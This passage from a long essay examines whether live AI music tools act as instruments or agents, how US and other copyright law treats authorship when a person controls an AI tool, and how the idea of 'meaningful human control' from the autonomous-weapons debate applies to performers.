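A system that keeps playing on its own is not necessarily a good partner. Some of Wu and colleagues' accompaniment models also kept playing, but they were independent only because they weren't following anybody. Voyager's independence is musically useful because the system nearly always keeps some connection to the player.

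Dependability is more complicated, because a system can give different results for several reasons:

- A fixed mapping uses only the current action: output = f(action).
- Sù, Wang's feedback instrument, also uses the recent past: output = f(action, history).
- Voyager adds chance: output = f(action, history, random numbers).

Sù pulls each of RAVE's latent numbers towards its previous value. If the previous value gets 80 percent of the weight and the new input 20 percent, then after a sudden change in input, the latent number covers 20 percent of the distance to its new value in the first step and 67 percent by the fifth. The same input can therefore sound different depending on what came before. A player can learn to allow for this, as pianists do when strings are still ringing under the pedal.

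A musician can learn through practice what a program tends to do, but can't remove the element of chance. Holzborn says that people playing with Voyager for the first time are tempted to test it with a few loud notes and then a few quiet ones, and that this doesn't work well. An engineer could make the program repeatable by fixing its sequence of random numbers, but a trombonist would benefit only by reproducing a whole performance almost exactly. A live accompaniment model is partly predictable. A player who asks Magenta RealTime 3 for drums can count on getting drums, but not the same fill twice.

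A performer also has to be able to override a system in time. *Strange post-human attractors* (2021), an article on improvising with algorithms, defines a performer's agency as the ability to intervene or influence "in a timely manner". With a gesture mapping, the performer's next movement replaces the last one. With Magenta RealTime 3, the player can change the style or the role, but about a third of a second of accompaniment plays before the change takes effect. With Voyager, the musician can play differently, though the system may not respond as they want, or someone can switch the computer off. Lewis's point is that a musician has much the same choice with a human duo partner.

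The three answers can conflict. Jam_bot kept playing after Jordan Rudess walked off the stage, which is a reason to call it an agent. But Rudess could see its next notes and had a switch to silence it, which gave him more control over it than he has over his bandmates. AI-terity moves to a new sound because the player has settled on one. The obvious way for the player to stop this is to keep moving, but that also changes the sound they wanted to keep. Rowe was right to make the distinction a continuum, but a single continuum isn't enough, since a system can be more like an agent on one question and more like an instrument on another.

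### A moving drone and an orchestra

In North Indian classical music, a four-stringed instrument called the tanpura sustains the tonic, the home note to which all the others relate. *The Moving Drone* (Shikarpur, Arul and Huang, 2026) replaces the tanpura with four three-second computer loops that Shikarpur fills with her own voice as she sings. The accompanying notes describe a drone that gains agency over the course of the piece, which lasts about 13 minutes.

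In the first movement, Shikarpur presses a button to record chosen notes, and the recordings go into the four loops in turn. In the second, the loops jump in pitch between four presets, each for a different raga, a melodic framework with its own notes and characteristic phrases. When the raga changes from Bihag to Bhairavi, for example, the loops drop by a semitone, and the note A changes from the seventh degree of the scale to the tonic. In the third movement, a generative model trained on Hindustani singing turns the recordings into other voices before they enter the loops. These voices are noisy and distorted, which the makers wanted in order to create tension.

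Losing the constant tonic badly disoriented Shikarpur at first. Each new recording replaces the oldest of four, so she learned to include the tonic in at least one of every four consecutive recordings to keep it in the loops. She also came to rely on each raga's characteristic phrases to find her place.

So the drone certainly affects what she sings, but by the three questions it remains close to an instrument for most of the piece. The loops continue when she stops, but they only repeat, and she controls what goes into them. Presets determine the pitch jumps and which singers the model imitates in the third movement. Only that movement adds a model whose output she can't predict in detail, and even there it works on material she has sung. When Shikarpur and colleagues call the drone increasingly "proactive", they describe how much the singer has to do in response more than how much the drone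 decides. They call the work unfinished and say they have not yet used the full range of their framework, which runs from reactive to proactive for both pitch and tone colour.

A much larger ensemble took up the question in October 2026, when the Boston Symphony Orchestra under Kent Nagano gave the first performances of Tod Machover's symphony *already and not yet*. Machover, who works at the MIT Media Lab, has long built instruments that respond to a musician's technique and extend what it can express. Dizikes (2026), in *Tod Machover’s new symphony plays with AI while reflecting on democracy*, notes that the cellist Yo-Yo Ma has played them. Machover calls them hyperinstruments, and by that name they belong near the instrument end of Rowe's continuum.

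The new work is harder to classify, and descriptions of it differ. MIT News' *AI takes the stage with BSO musicians* refers to an "AI instrument" that Machover developed with the graduate student Manaswi Mishra. Machover says in the article that it will always vary, colour or extend the musician's part, but that he can't fully determine how. MIT News' *As AI fears rise, a composer puts it on stage*, which summarises a newspaper report, describes an AI system that listens to the musicians and adds improvisations. According to MIT News' *How an orchestra’s experiment with AI can make for a better democracy*, the critic Mark Swed wrote in a review that the piece "doesn't trust the heartless machines for answers" and treats the musicians as creative artists.

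These descriptions are compatible. Machover and Mishra designed the system, so Machover can rely on the kind of response he will get, though not on its details. For him, it is a loosely controlled instrument. A violinist in the orchestra, who did not design it and has a part to play, may hear the same sounds as coming from an extra musician. How far the violinist can override the system depends on practical arrangements, such as whether the players, the conductor or a technician can turn it down.

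### What depends on the label

Whether people see a system as an instrument or an agent affects how they practise. Someone who sees it as an instrument will repeat a gesture until it works, which is sensible with a Wekinator mapping but mostly useless with Voyager, while someone who sees it as an agent will listen more and test less. Stefánsdóttir chose to get to know her models by improvising with them, which shaped what she could learn about them.

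Whether a tool is an instrument or an agent also changes what counts as a fault. If a gesture mapping ignores a movement, its builder will look for a broken sensor or a bad training example, but Lewis deliberately made Voyager able to ignore performers. It would be a mistake to judge Voyager by its repeatability, which Lewis didn't want, or to praise independence in a gesture tracker for hearing-impaired users.

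Audiences probably also hear a performance differently if the programme tells them the computer is improvising. Lewis's experience with abrupt changes suggests that listeners readily attribute intentions to a system and readily stop doing so. An experiment could test the effect of the label by playing the same recording to two groups, telling one that the system is an instrument and the other that it is an improviser.

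Calling software a partner rather than an instrument doesn't change its delay, training data, presets or off switch, or make it answerable for the result. One of Stefánsdóttir's models learned from six musicians, and it favoured the sounds of her colleagues from the laboratory over the baroque violin, the Vietnamese zither and the Vietnamese lute. She and Magnusson trace this preference, which one could call a co-creator's taste, to a bias against quiet instruments, and their remedy is to let musicians retrain such models.

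## Does control over an AI tool make its user the legal author?

Musicians disagree about whether a computer is an instrument or an agent, and US copyright officials have asked much the same question since the 1960s. In 1965 Abraham Kaminstein, then head of the US Copyright Office, asked whether the computer was "merely being an assisting instrument" or whether a machine had conceived and executed the artistic elements of a work. The Office quotes him in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), its report on the output of generative models. Under its approach, people author whatever expression they determined, the rest has no author, and software can't be a co-author even if a musician calls it a partner.

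### Ideas and expression

Copyright protects the particular way someone expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. Anyone can write a sad piano piece about rain, for example, but copyright can protect the notes of a particular piece. The US Supreme Court has defined an author as someone who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression". Control over an AI tool matters because it shows whether the user did that translation.

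In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court held that a photographer was the author of his photograph, rejecting the defendant's argument that it had no author because a machine had made it. The photographer had posed the sitter, chosen the costume and draperies, and arranged the light and shade, and the camera recorded those decisions.

Courts have been stricter with people who only describe what they want. In *S.O.S. v. Payday*, a woman told programmers what tasks her company's software should perform, and an appeals court held that this did not make her an author. In another case, a man gave a printer such specific directions for combining a set of maps that the printer needed only to transcribe them. He was the author, although the printer did the physical work.

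Copyright requires only a tiny amount of creativity, but effort can't replace it. The US Supreme Court rejected the "sweat of the brow" theory, which held that effort could earn copyright, in 1991. Some musicians credited themselves with songs made in Rhapsody Refiner because of the work they had put in. To claim authorship in court, they would have to point to the musical ideas they had worked out in notes.

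### Prompts, drawings and edits

In *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), the Copyright Office summed up its test as whether "a human author has determined sufficient expressive elements". It concluded that prompts alone didn't meet this test with the technology generally available at the time.

To illustrate this, the Office gave Google's Gemini a long prompt for a photograph of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The picture showed the cat and the pipe but not the "highly detailed wood" in the prompt. Gemini also filled in whatever the prompt left open, such as the cat's breed and pose, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. The same prompt later produced a very different cat.

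The U.S. Copyright Office compares repeated prompting to re-rolling dice and doesn't count it, or choosing the best result, as authorship. One group told the Office that a user who keeps prompting until the picture is right is like a painter who keeps dabbing at a canvas. Professor Daniel Gervais replied that someone who goes to a gallery wanting a picture of an elephant at sunset hasn't painted the one they find there.

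Professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag argued that a prompt should be enough for authorship if it is so detailed that the output reflects the user's original conception. An article in the National Law Review objects that many artists work by adopting accidents, citing Jackson Pollock's action painting. The Copyright Office had addressed Pollock in its report, noting that he chose the colours, the number of layers and the placement of each addition, and carried out these choices with his own body. In the Office's view, authorship depends on how much control a person has, and an unpredictable result doesn't rule it out.

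That reply is convincing when a system returns a finished picture for the user to accept or reject, but less convincing when the user steers the system while it is generating, as Pollock steered the paint.

Users have a better claim when their own work remains visible in the output. In 2023 the Office registered *Rose Enigma*, a realistic picture that the artist Kris Kashtanova generated from a prompt and a hand-drawn mask with roses. The registration covers the outline of the mask, the position of the nose and mouth, and the placement of four leaves, because these remained visible in the picture. It doesn't cover the realistic lips and rosebuds or the lighting. Later that year the Office refused to register *Suryast*, which a program made by applying the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to the applicant's photograph. The photograph was not clearly visible in the result, and the applicant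 had too little control over how the program generated it.

People can also own the copyright in what they do with generated material afterwards. Kashtanova made the images for the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* with Midjourney, an image generator. The book's copyright registration covers the text and the selection and arrangement of pictures and text, but not the generated pictures. Arranging only two or three elements is generally not enough for copyright protection.

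### A registration based on editing

On 30 January 2025, the day after the report came out, the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, a picture of a stained-glass face with a third eye. Kent Keirsey, head of the AI company Invoke, had started with a generated image and changed it by inpainting, which regenerates only the region the user marks. He decided where to inpaint and chose among several results. PetaPixel's *This is the First-Ever AI Image to Be Granted Copyright Protection* (2025) reports roughly 35 edits.

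Invoke claimed copyright in the selection, coordination and arrangement of the inpainted pieces, but not in the pieces themselves. The Office refused the application in August 2024 but, according to Mondaq's *A Landmark Ruling US Copyright Office Grants Protection to AI Assisted Artwork*, reversed its decision after reviewing a video of Keirsey's process. Patry Copyright Blog's *Cheese and AI* (2025) remarks that the final picture looks much like the original generated one, and that the editing took only ten minutes.

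The distinction is narrow, because Keirsey got each piece by choosing among generated options, and choosing a whole picture that way would not have earned him copyright in it. But he also decided where each piece went, and no single prompt or result determined how the pieces fitted together.

According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI-generated image received copyright registration based on “selection, coordination, and arrangement”* (2025), Invoke, not Keirsey, is the legal author even of the arrangement, because US law can treat an employer as the author of an employee's work.

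### The law in late 2026

In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the best-known US ruling on AI authorship, a federal appeals court in Washington held that an author must be human. The court didn't settle how much control makes a user the author, because Stephen Thaler had named his software as the author and said that he played no part in generating the image. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, as Mills (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*. That left the ruling in place, but the Supreme Court did not itself decide whether an author must be human.

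*Allen v. Perlmutter* bears more directly on whether control over an AI tool makes its user the author. Jason Allen entered at least 624 prompts into Midjourney, chose an image, edited it in Photoshop and enlarged it. The result, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, won a state art competition in 2022. The U.S. Copyright Office was willing to consider registering Allen's own edits if he disclaimed the generated image, but he wanted to register the whole work.

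The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which argues one side of the case, maintains that Allen could only accept or reject whole images. This is slightly overstated. The filing also describes his use of a Midjourney feature that generates four new images similar to a chosen one, so an earlier choice affected later results.

Allen compares his use of AI to using a camera. The Office replies that nothing in his description resembles posing a subject or arranging costumes. It can't compare his prompts with the picture, because he refused to disclose them, saying that would be like explaining a magic trick.

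The latest entry on Law360's page tracking *Allen v. Perlmutter*, dated 20 January 2026, reports the Office's filing, not a ruling. A decision may not help users of live tools, since the judge could uphold the refusal solely because Allen would not disclaim the generated material. The Office also says the case does not concern newer models that let users edit an image step by step in plain English.

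A Chinese court has reasoned differently about repeated prompting. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), as the U.S. Copyright Office summarises it, the Beijing Internet Court held that a picture made with the image generator Stable Diffusion qualified for copyright and that the user was its author. He had selected more than 150 prompts and then made adjustments, which the court took as evidence of his personal expression. The judgment doesn't bind other Chinese courts. Japanese guidelines from 2024 also treat the number of attempts and the choice among outputs as relevant.

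A United Kingdom statute that predates generative AI protects computer-generated works even when they have no human author. Under the statute, the author is the person who makes the "arrangements" necessary for the work. For a generated song, that could be the user or perhaps the company that runs the service. The British government opened a new consultation on the subject in December 2024.

### Applying the tests to live tools

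The US position on a single prompt is fairly clear, but there is no known ruling on a live camera installation or a live music model. The last three rows of this table are therefore analysis based on the nearest cases.

| Use | What the person controls | What US copyright probably covers |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt for a song | The request | The prompt's wording, if creative enough |
| Objects under a camera, turned into waves | Layout, light and timing | At most the layout |
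| Live music steered with style sliders | The styles and when they change | Perhaps the order of the sections, but not the notes |
| Violin with live accompaniment | The violin part, and some of what the accompaniment responds to | The violin part |

Someone who types "melancholy techno with a flute" and receives a song has supplied an idea, while the model determined the melody, rhythm and sound. Any lyrics the user wrote are still theirs. The Beijing court's reasoning would not clearly help the user, since one prompt involves far less choice than 150 prompts followed by adjustments.

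*Learning to See*, which turns a camera's view of objects on a table into images of waves or flowers, is a harder case. US copyright requires a work to exist in some fixed form, so someone would first have to record the picture. A person who folds a cloth, darkens the input and waits for the right moment makes choices much like a photographer's. But Akten's network replaces the cloth with foam that nobody arranged, while Sarony's camera recorded the costume he had chosen.

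The result falls between *Rose Enigma* and *Suryast*. The folds may still determine where the waves break, but the heavy blur removes almost everything else about the cloth. An artist who carefully arranged many objects would have a better claim to copyright than one who laid a single cable across a cloth. Scott Eaton has a stronger case, because his pen lines guide the shape of the generated bodies. If his drawing remains recognisable, copyright should cover it, but not the shading that the network adds.

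Visitors to the installation supply the layout, while Akten chose the photographs, the blur and the training method. Akten's choices influence every picture, but claiming copyright in all the pictures would come close to claiming a method of making them, which US copyright doesn't protect. Artists who carefully choose their training data face a similar problem. Viewers may recognise the resulting style as the artist's, but copyright law treats style as an idea and doesn't protect it.

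With a live music model, whether the performer is the legal author depends on what they contribute. The first version of Magenta RealTime generates 24,000 tokens a minute, while a performer who moves a style slider every ten seconds makes six adjustments in that time. Making so few adjustments doesn't rule out authorship, because a photographer may also make only a few choices while the camera records millions of pixels. But those pixels follow from the scene in front of the lens, whereas a slider marked "flute" doesn't determine a melody.

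The performer has one argument that Allen lacks. Each adjustment changes music that is already playing, and the model continues from its recent output, so steering it differs from generating a new random result. The performer might therefore claim authorship of the overall course of the piece, such as when the flute enters and when the techno fades. A court could still treat the slider movements as a series of prompts, because the performer makes them before hearing the music they lead to.

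A violinist who plays with Magenta RealTime 3 has a much simpler claim. Any original line she composes or improvises is hers, just as it would be without the accompaniment. Influencing the accompaniment probably doesn't make her its author. If a guitarist plays a phrase into the first version and the model repeats it recognisably, the phrase should remain the guitarist's, like the leaves in *Rose Enigma*. If the model takes up only the mood or loudness, the guitarist has no recognisable phrase to claim.

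The amount of live control can therefore be a poor guide to legal authorship. Someone who steers a model for an hour may own very little of the recording, while an editor who creatively rearranges dozens of pieces of that recording may own the arrangement without having steered the model.

Other people may still be free to copy the generated pieces. Guadamuz (2026), in *AI has no copyright?*, describes people who announce that they will copy popular AI works on the grounds that these works have no copyright. Under the US approach, that assumption is reasonable for raw output, but not for a video that someone has edited creatively or set to their own music.

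Performers who want to claim authorship of more than their own playing will need evidence of what they determined, as Keirsey had with his video. A musician could save the control movements along with the sound, then generate the passage again from the same random numbers, once with those movements and once without. Comparing the two versions would show what the musician had changed, though a court would still have to decide whether the change was expression or only an idea.

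## Do these tools give meaningful human control?

Saved control movements can help show what a musician changed, but not whether the musician intended the change or could have foreseen it. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had a similar worry about soldiers who press a button because a computer prompts them. They called for "meaningful human control", a term Akten later borrowed for art.

### A term from the weapons debate

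*Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credits the term "meaningful human control" to Article 36, a British campaign group. The group used it in *Killer Robots* (2013), a response to the British government's promise that weapons would "always be under human control". Article 36 found this promise too vague. A 2011 defence ministry document had called it "only a small technical step" to let a drone fire on the basis of its own sensors, and had considered this legal if the system could apply the laws of war. Somebody would still set the limits of the drone's mission, so a government could describe even that as human control.

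Article 36 therefore set requirements for each attack. The people responsible need adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the likely effects. A human operator must take a positive action to start the attack, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, give the example of a person who sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb goes on. The person fires every shot but knows nothing about the targets or the consequences, so the control is "far from meaningful".

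Horowitz and Scharre also warn against demanding too much. Another campaign group had wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a way to abort any attack quickly. But nobody can call back a thrown rock, and armies have fired at places they couldn't fully observe since catapults were invented. A pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers. Horowitz and Scharre still count this as meaningful control, because the pilot judges the situation and understands how the missile will behave. They require that people make informed, conscious decisions, have enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and are trained to use a weapon that has been tested.

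In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) likewise argue that pressing "fire" when a computer indicates is not enough if the person lacks "cognitive clarity or awareness". According to their briefing for UN delegates, people have more control over any technology if it is predictable, reliable and transparent, if they have accurate information, if they can intervene in time, and if someone is accountable. "In time" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the harm it could do.

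Governments have yet to agree on rules for AI weapons. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that UN talks ended on 21 November 2026 with a plan to work out a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to make it binding.

### Tracking and tracing

By 2018 many states and campaigners supported meaningful human control, but engineers had no detailed theory of what to build. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) based one on the philosophy of free will. The philosophers Fischer and Ravizza had argued that people are morally responsible for an action if the way they decided on it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who can't go outside to help someone, despite seeing good reason to, fails the first condition, and a brainwashed person fails the second. Santoni de Sio and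 van den Hoven applied both conditions to people and machines acting together.

Their version of the first condition is tracking. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. They adapt the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which tests a belief by considering whether the person would still hold it if the facts were different. In simplified form, a system tracks a reason if two statements are true:

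- When the person has the reason, the system acts on it.
- If the person did not have the reason, the system would act differently.

A system can satisfy the first statement by luck. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies almost perfectly. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier was detecting the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Some of the cellist's early bowing classifiers in Wekinator probably had a similar fault.

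The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may hold them responsible, but need not be operating the system at the time. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely, but we trace the accident back to the decision to drink before driving.

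The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then nobody meets the condition, even though everyone has acted in good faith. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this a responsibility gap.

Meeting both conditions doesn't make a system's actions good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have meaningful control over the weapon, and is therefore clearly to blame.

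Later work made the theory more practical. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* applied tracking to cars that can switch between human and automated driving, and compared it with the idea of control in engineering and traffic psychology. *Meaningful human control* (2021) turned tracking and tracing into four properties that engineers can design for, which it describes as necessary but perhaps not sufficient for such control. One is that people's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system.

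*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes proximal tracking, which concerns a person's immediate reasons, from distal tracking, which concerns their wider ones. A system can be perfect at proximal tracking and still fail at distal tracking. For example, a car might respond to every turn of the steering wheel while its navigation system takes the driver to the wrong town.

### Akten's three conditions

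In the weapons debate, meaningful human control usually marks a threshold that a weapon must reach to be acceptable. Akten drops the threshold and treats it as a continuum, much as one can consider a work more or less creative without deciding where creativity begins. The aim is then to give an artist as much of this control as possible. Akten names three conditions:

- **Intent.** The system must turn what the person wants into what it produces. The person may start with no goal and find one while exploring.
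- **Predictability.** The person must be able to learn what their actions will do, though not immediately or perfectly.
- **Accountability and expression.** The person's informed decisions led to this particular result, so they can answer for it, and it carries their personal signature.

Accountability largely follows from the other two conditions, as Akten presents it, but expression is a further requirement. A photocopier predictably does what its user intends, and the user can answer for the copies, but nobody would recognise the user's style in them.

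Akten compares three interfaces, each with a row of faders, to show why predictability matters. In the first, the faders are not connected to anything, so the person has no control. In the second, each fader sets the seed of a random number generator, so every movement changes the picture in a way the person can't predict. In the third, the faders steer a neural network, but in ways the person can't understand. Akten considers all three equivalent in terms of meaningful control, and says that adjusting the individual numbers of a latent vector is typically like the third.

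This is a little too strong, because neighbouring points in latent space usually give similar pictures, whereas neighbouring seeds give unrelated ones. If a fader has 100 positions and only one gives the picture a person wants, they need about 50 tries on average when the positions are random seeds. If the pictures instead get steadily closer to the target as the fader approaches the right position, the person can compare two neighbouring positions near the middle, discard the half on the worse side, and repeat. This takes at most 14 tries, even if they don't know what the fader represents.

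Akten has in mind a situation with hundreds of faders that each change several things at once, which makes the search far harder. But the argument then depends on the person and how much they have practised. A visitor may find the faders no better than random controls, while someone who has spent a month with them may find them quite usable.

Akten had built interactive systems for almost two decades, wrote the software for the thesis, and judged it by whether it could produce work that carried the artist's intent and signature. The thesis includes no user studies, so it can't show how much meaningful control other people would have. Researchers could test predictability fairly simply by asking players to describe the result they expect before they move a control, then repeating the test after some practice.

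### A mapping, a latent space and an accompanist

The table shows how both accounts apply to a gesture mapping trained in Wekinator, an instrument that moves through the latent space of a network such as RAVE, and a live accompanist such as Magenta RealTime 3. The entries are inferences from how the tools work, not published findings.

| | Gesture mapping | Latent-space instrument | Live accompanist |
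|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Good if the examples are | Good for learned movements | Better for style than for sudden changes |
| Tracing | Usually to the player | To the player, after practice | Often split between player and developers |
| Intent | Demonstrated in advance | Often found while playing | Mostly broad |
| Predictability | High near the examples | Low at first | In kind, not in detail |
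| Accountability and expression | Strong | Grows with skill | Strong for the player's own part |

The gesture mapping gives the most meaningful human control because the same person usually trains it, plays it and faces the audience. If the player had wanted a different pitch at a certain hand height, they would have recorded a different example, and the mapping would have changed to match.

The accounts lead to different conclusions when the trainer and the player are different people. In *Sound Control*, a therapist trains an instrument for a disabled child and might hide a dog's bark where the child will find it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to track the reasons of a designer or another relevant person instead of the operator's. The therapist knows what the instrument does and is responsible for the session, so the instrument could well be under meaningful human control.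 Akten's conditions concern the person expressing themselves through the system, and by that standard the child has little meaningful control until they learn where the sounds are and begin to use them on purpose. Both conclusions are useful to a therapist, who is responsible for the session and needs to know what the child can do.

A latent-space instrument can fail at tracking even when a slider has a clear name. For example, the "glasses" slider also ages the face. An artist who wants only glasses gets the same older face as an artist who wants both changes, so the slider does not respond to the difference between their intentions. Learning to expect the ageing makes the slider more predictable, but it doesn't let the artist add glasses alone.

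Whether a musician has meaningful control over an AI accompanist depends largely on what the musician is supposed to control. Article 36 insisted on control over individual attacks because it considered setting the limits of a mission insufficient. If a guitarist has to control each accompanying note, Magenta RealTime 3 gives very little control, since the guitarist chooses only the style and role and influences the rest by playing. If the guitarist only has to control the passage as a whole, the tool gives much more. Horowitz and Scharre describe similar levels of control in a ground attack, where one officer sets the rules, another authorises the mission, and each soldier decides whether to shoot. They regard all of these decisions as meaningful. A bandleader who tells a drummer to play more quietly also has real control over the music without choosing each drum stroke.

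Wu and colleagues came close to testing tracking when they gave their accompaniment models a recording from the wrong song. Models that fitted the right song no better than the wrong one might have produced good music by chance, but they would have played much the same for somebody else. The test measured responsiveness to sound, which is only a rough guide to what a player wants. It would be useful to repeat it with Magenta RealTime 3, whose training is meant to prevent this lack of responsiveness.

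The tracing condition is also harder to meet with an accompanist. The developers understand the model but aren't responsible for the concert, and the performer, who is, may misjudge the model. The violinist Charles Yang worked with Magenta's developers before performing, so he was in a good position to meet both parts of the condition. Someone who downloads the model on the afternoon of a concert is probably not in that position. They can still accept responsibility for taking the risk, but it would be unfair to blame them for every wrong chord as if they had played it.

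### When the performer wants a surprise

Predictability is an awkward requirement for performers who choose a system because it surprises them. Akten allows for some surprise, since a person doesn't have to foresee every detail. Suppose a program picks eight notes at random from a five-note scale. The performer has a 1 in 390,625 chance of predicting the exact phrase, but knows it will contain no note outside the scale. If they care about the mood and not the melody, that may be predictable enough. Akten still holds that control declines when the system becomes too unpredictable for the person to understand and use.

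Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. The person can't predict the result, but knowingly chose a random method and so can't blame the coin. Similarly, a musician who takes an unstable instrument on stage can be responsible for what it does, even when it surprises them, because they understood the risk when they chose it.

The coin toss shows that the person is responsible, but not that the coin tracks their reasons for preferring heads or tails. But a performer may have a reason to want surprise itself. One could say that a system tracks this reason if it surprises the performer when they want it to and stops when they don't. This goes beyond what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote, but it fits their test.

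The Spring Spyre passes fairly well. Sonami trains it to be more or less predictable, and can freeze its inputs when she finds a sound she wants to keep. Wang and Pushkarna's program offers a similar choice through three levels of initiative. Given a request for a cat party, it can keep to what the user wrote, add something likely, such as a party table, or add something less expected, such as a disco ball. The user can't predict the disco ball, but decides whether to allow additions like it.

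George Lewis wanted Voyager to be able to ignore the musician, so its independence tracks his reasons as its designer. A saxophonist who wants the program to follow for the next eight bars has no dependable way to make it do so, though Lewis would not consider this a defect. Voyager can therefore be under meaningful human control in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense while giving the saxophonist very little of the control Akten seeks.

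Performers can always say afterwards that they wanted an accident, so there is a risk of crediting them with control too easily. In a studio, keeping a strange sound that one could have deleted is some evidence of intention. On stage, the performer can't delete a sound the audience has already heard. How they trained the system before the concert, what they rehearsed and whether they kept a way to stop it are then better evidence than what they say later.

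### Training data the performer never chose

Akten acknowledges that artists who build their own datasets have a very high level of meaningful control over their images. But Akten's thesis is about control over the model once it has its data. A performer who uses someone else's model can therefore do well on Akten's three conditions, as long as they learn to predict the model's behavior and get the results they intend.

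These tools may not give meaningful control to people with unusual intentions. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), which applies meaningful human control to generative art, reports an argument by Pozzi and Santoni de Sio that users lack such control if a system accepts only preferences the model can recognise and systematically excludes others. For example, a live music model trained mostly on stock music might respond well to "techno" and "flute" but turn a request for an unfamiliar regional style into the nearest common one. The performer could move a slider at any moment and hear the effect, but no setting would produce the style they asked for.

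Murray-Smith raises a related concern about where any system gets the additional information it needs to do more than its user specified. This information may come from the user's own past behaviour or from people whom the system treats as similar, and sometimes it reflects a company's priorities instead of the user's. In a live music model, much of it comes from the musicians in the training data, so the accompaniment may follow their habits where the performer expressed no preference, and occasionally where the performer did.

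One could object that no musician chooses everything about an instrument. Pianists didn't choose to divide the octave into twelve notes, and a piano can't play the pitches in between, but few people would say that pianists lack meaningful control.

The objection is right that performers don't have to choose the training data themselves, but a trained model's limits are harder to find than a piano's. A pianist can see the twelve keys in each octave and soon finds out which notes are missing. A music model produces something plausible for nearly every request, so a performer may conclude that they described a style badly when the model can't reproduce it well. Tracing requires somebody to understand such limits, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that designers must make it reasonably easy for users to check whether a system will let them do what they should. Designers of a music model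 could start by listing the styles in its training data and giving examples of known failures. Letting performers add their own recordings and retrain the model would go further.

Tools that measure a person's contribution can cause a similar narrowing. *Man, Machine, and Masterpiece* (2026) describes ArtSplit, which shows people how much they contributed to a generated image. One content creator wanted to use it because they felt they lacked control without it. An academic artist worried that it could give a false sense of control because it counts only the kinds of action it can track, and that artists might gradually limit themselves to those.

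### Is continuous control enough?

The fader argument shows that a fast response can't settle whether these tools give meaningful human control, although latency is much easier to measure than intention.

Suppose a performer wants a certain brightness, and each fader movement in the right direction removes a quarter of the remaining error. After five such movements, 24 percent of the error is left. If each movement is instead in the wrong direction and increases the error by a quarter, the error triples after five movements. If the performer guesses the direction each time, the error stays the same on average. These results are the same even if the system responds instantly.

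Quick feedback helps if the fader behaves consistently, because the performer will notice the first wrong move and reverse it. Continuous control can lead to meaningful control in this way, which is why Akten wants both. With a delay of several seconds, the performer may not be able to tell which movement caused which change. But the performer still has to learn how the control works, and most participants in Scurto and colleagues' pilot study couldn't even tell whether their clicks had any influence.

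*Human-controllable AI* (2025) distinguishes classical control theory, which concerns the causal links between a controller and a system, from meaningful human control, which concerns whether the system's behaviour fits the controller's moral reasons, intentions and goals. For example, an AI accompanist could follow a singer's tempo, key and loudness from moment to moment and still turn a lament into something cheerful. In the terms of *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, it would have excellent proximal tracking but poor distal tracking. The singer could keep correcting it, but would then spend the performance managing the accompaniment.

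Continuous control isn't necessary either. Akten says the video editor Adobe Premiere gives meaningful control, although hardly anyone would perform with it live. Editors can inspect each cut, undo it and try again before anyone else sees the film. A composer who writes for an orchestra may sit in the audience during the concert, unable to change the music.

People can have meaningful control over actions they cannot undo, such as playing a note on stage or throwing a rock in combat. A performer may likewise have meaningful control even when Magenta RealTime 3 has already determined the next short stretch of accompaniment, if they know what kind of accompaniment it will be. Although a fixed limit on delay in milliseconds may be a very good requirement for a drum, it would therefore be a poor definition of meaningful control.

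Akten also draws on research into flow, the state of being completely absorbed in an activity. People in this state typically feel a sense of agency and receive immediate feedback, and Akten infers from this that flow requires meaningful human control. But the research, as Akten presents it, supports only the claim that flow requires a feeling of agency. A player could be absorbed in an instrument whose responses they partly misunderstand, and many beginners probably are. Their absorption may be enjoyable and may lead to real control with practice, but it shouldn't count as evidence that they already have that control.

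### What carries over to other AI systems

Some lessons from these tools should apply well beyond art, although the argument rests mostly on comparison because the studies of musicians didn't test other uses of AI. The clearest lesson is that people need practice. Players learn what an instrument can do by using it repeatedly, and Horowitz and Scharre say that people who operate weapons must be trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want new forms of training and licensing for drivers of partly automated cars, because a driver who is legally responsible for taking over may still be unable or unmotivated to do it.

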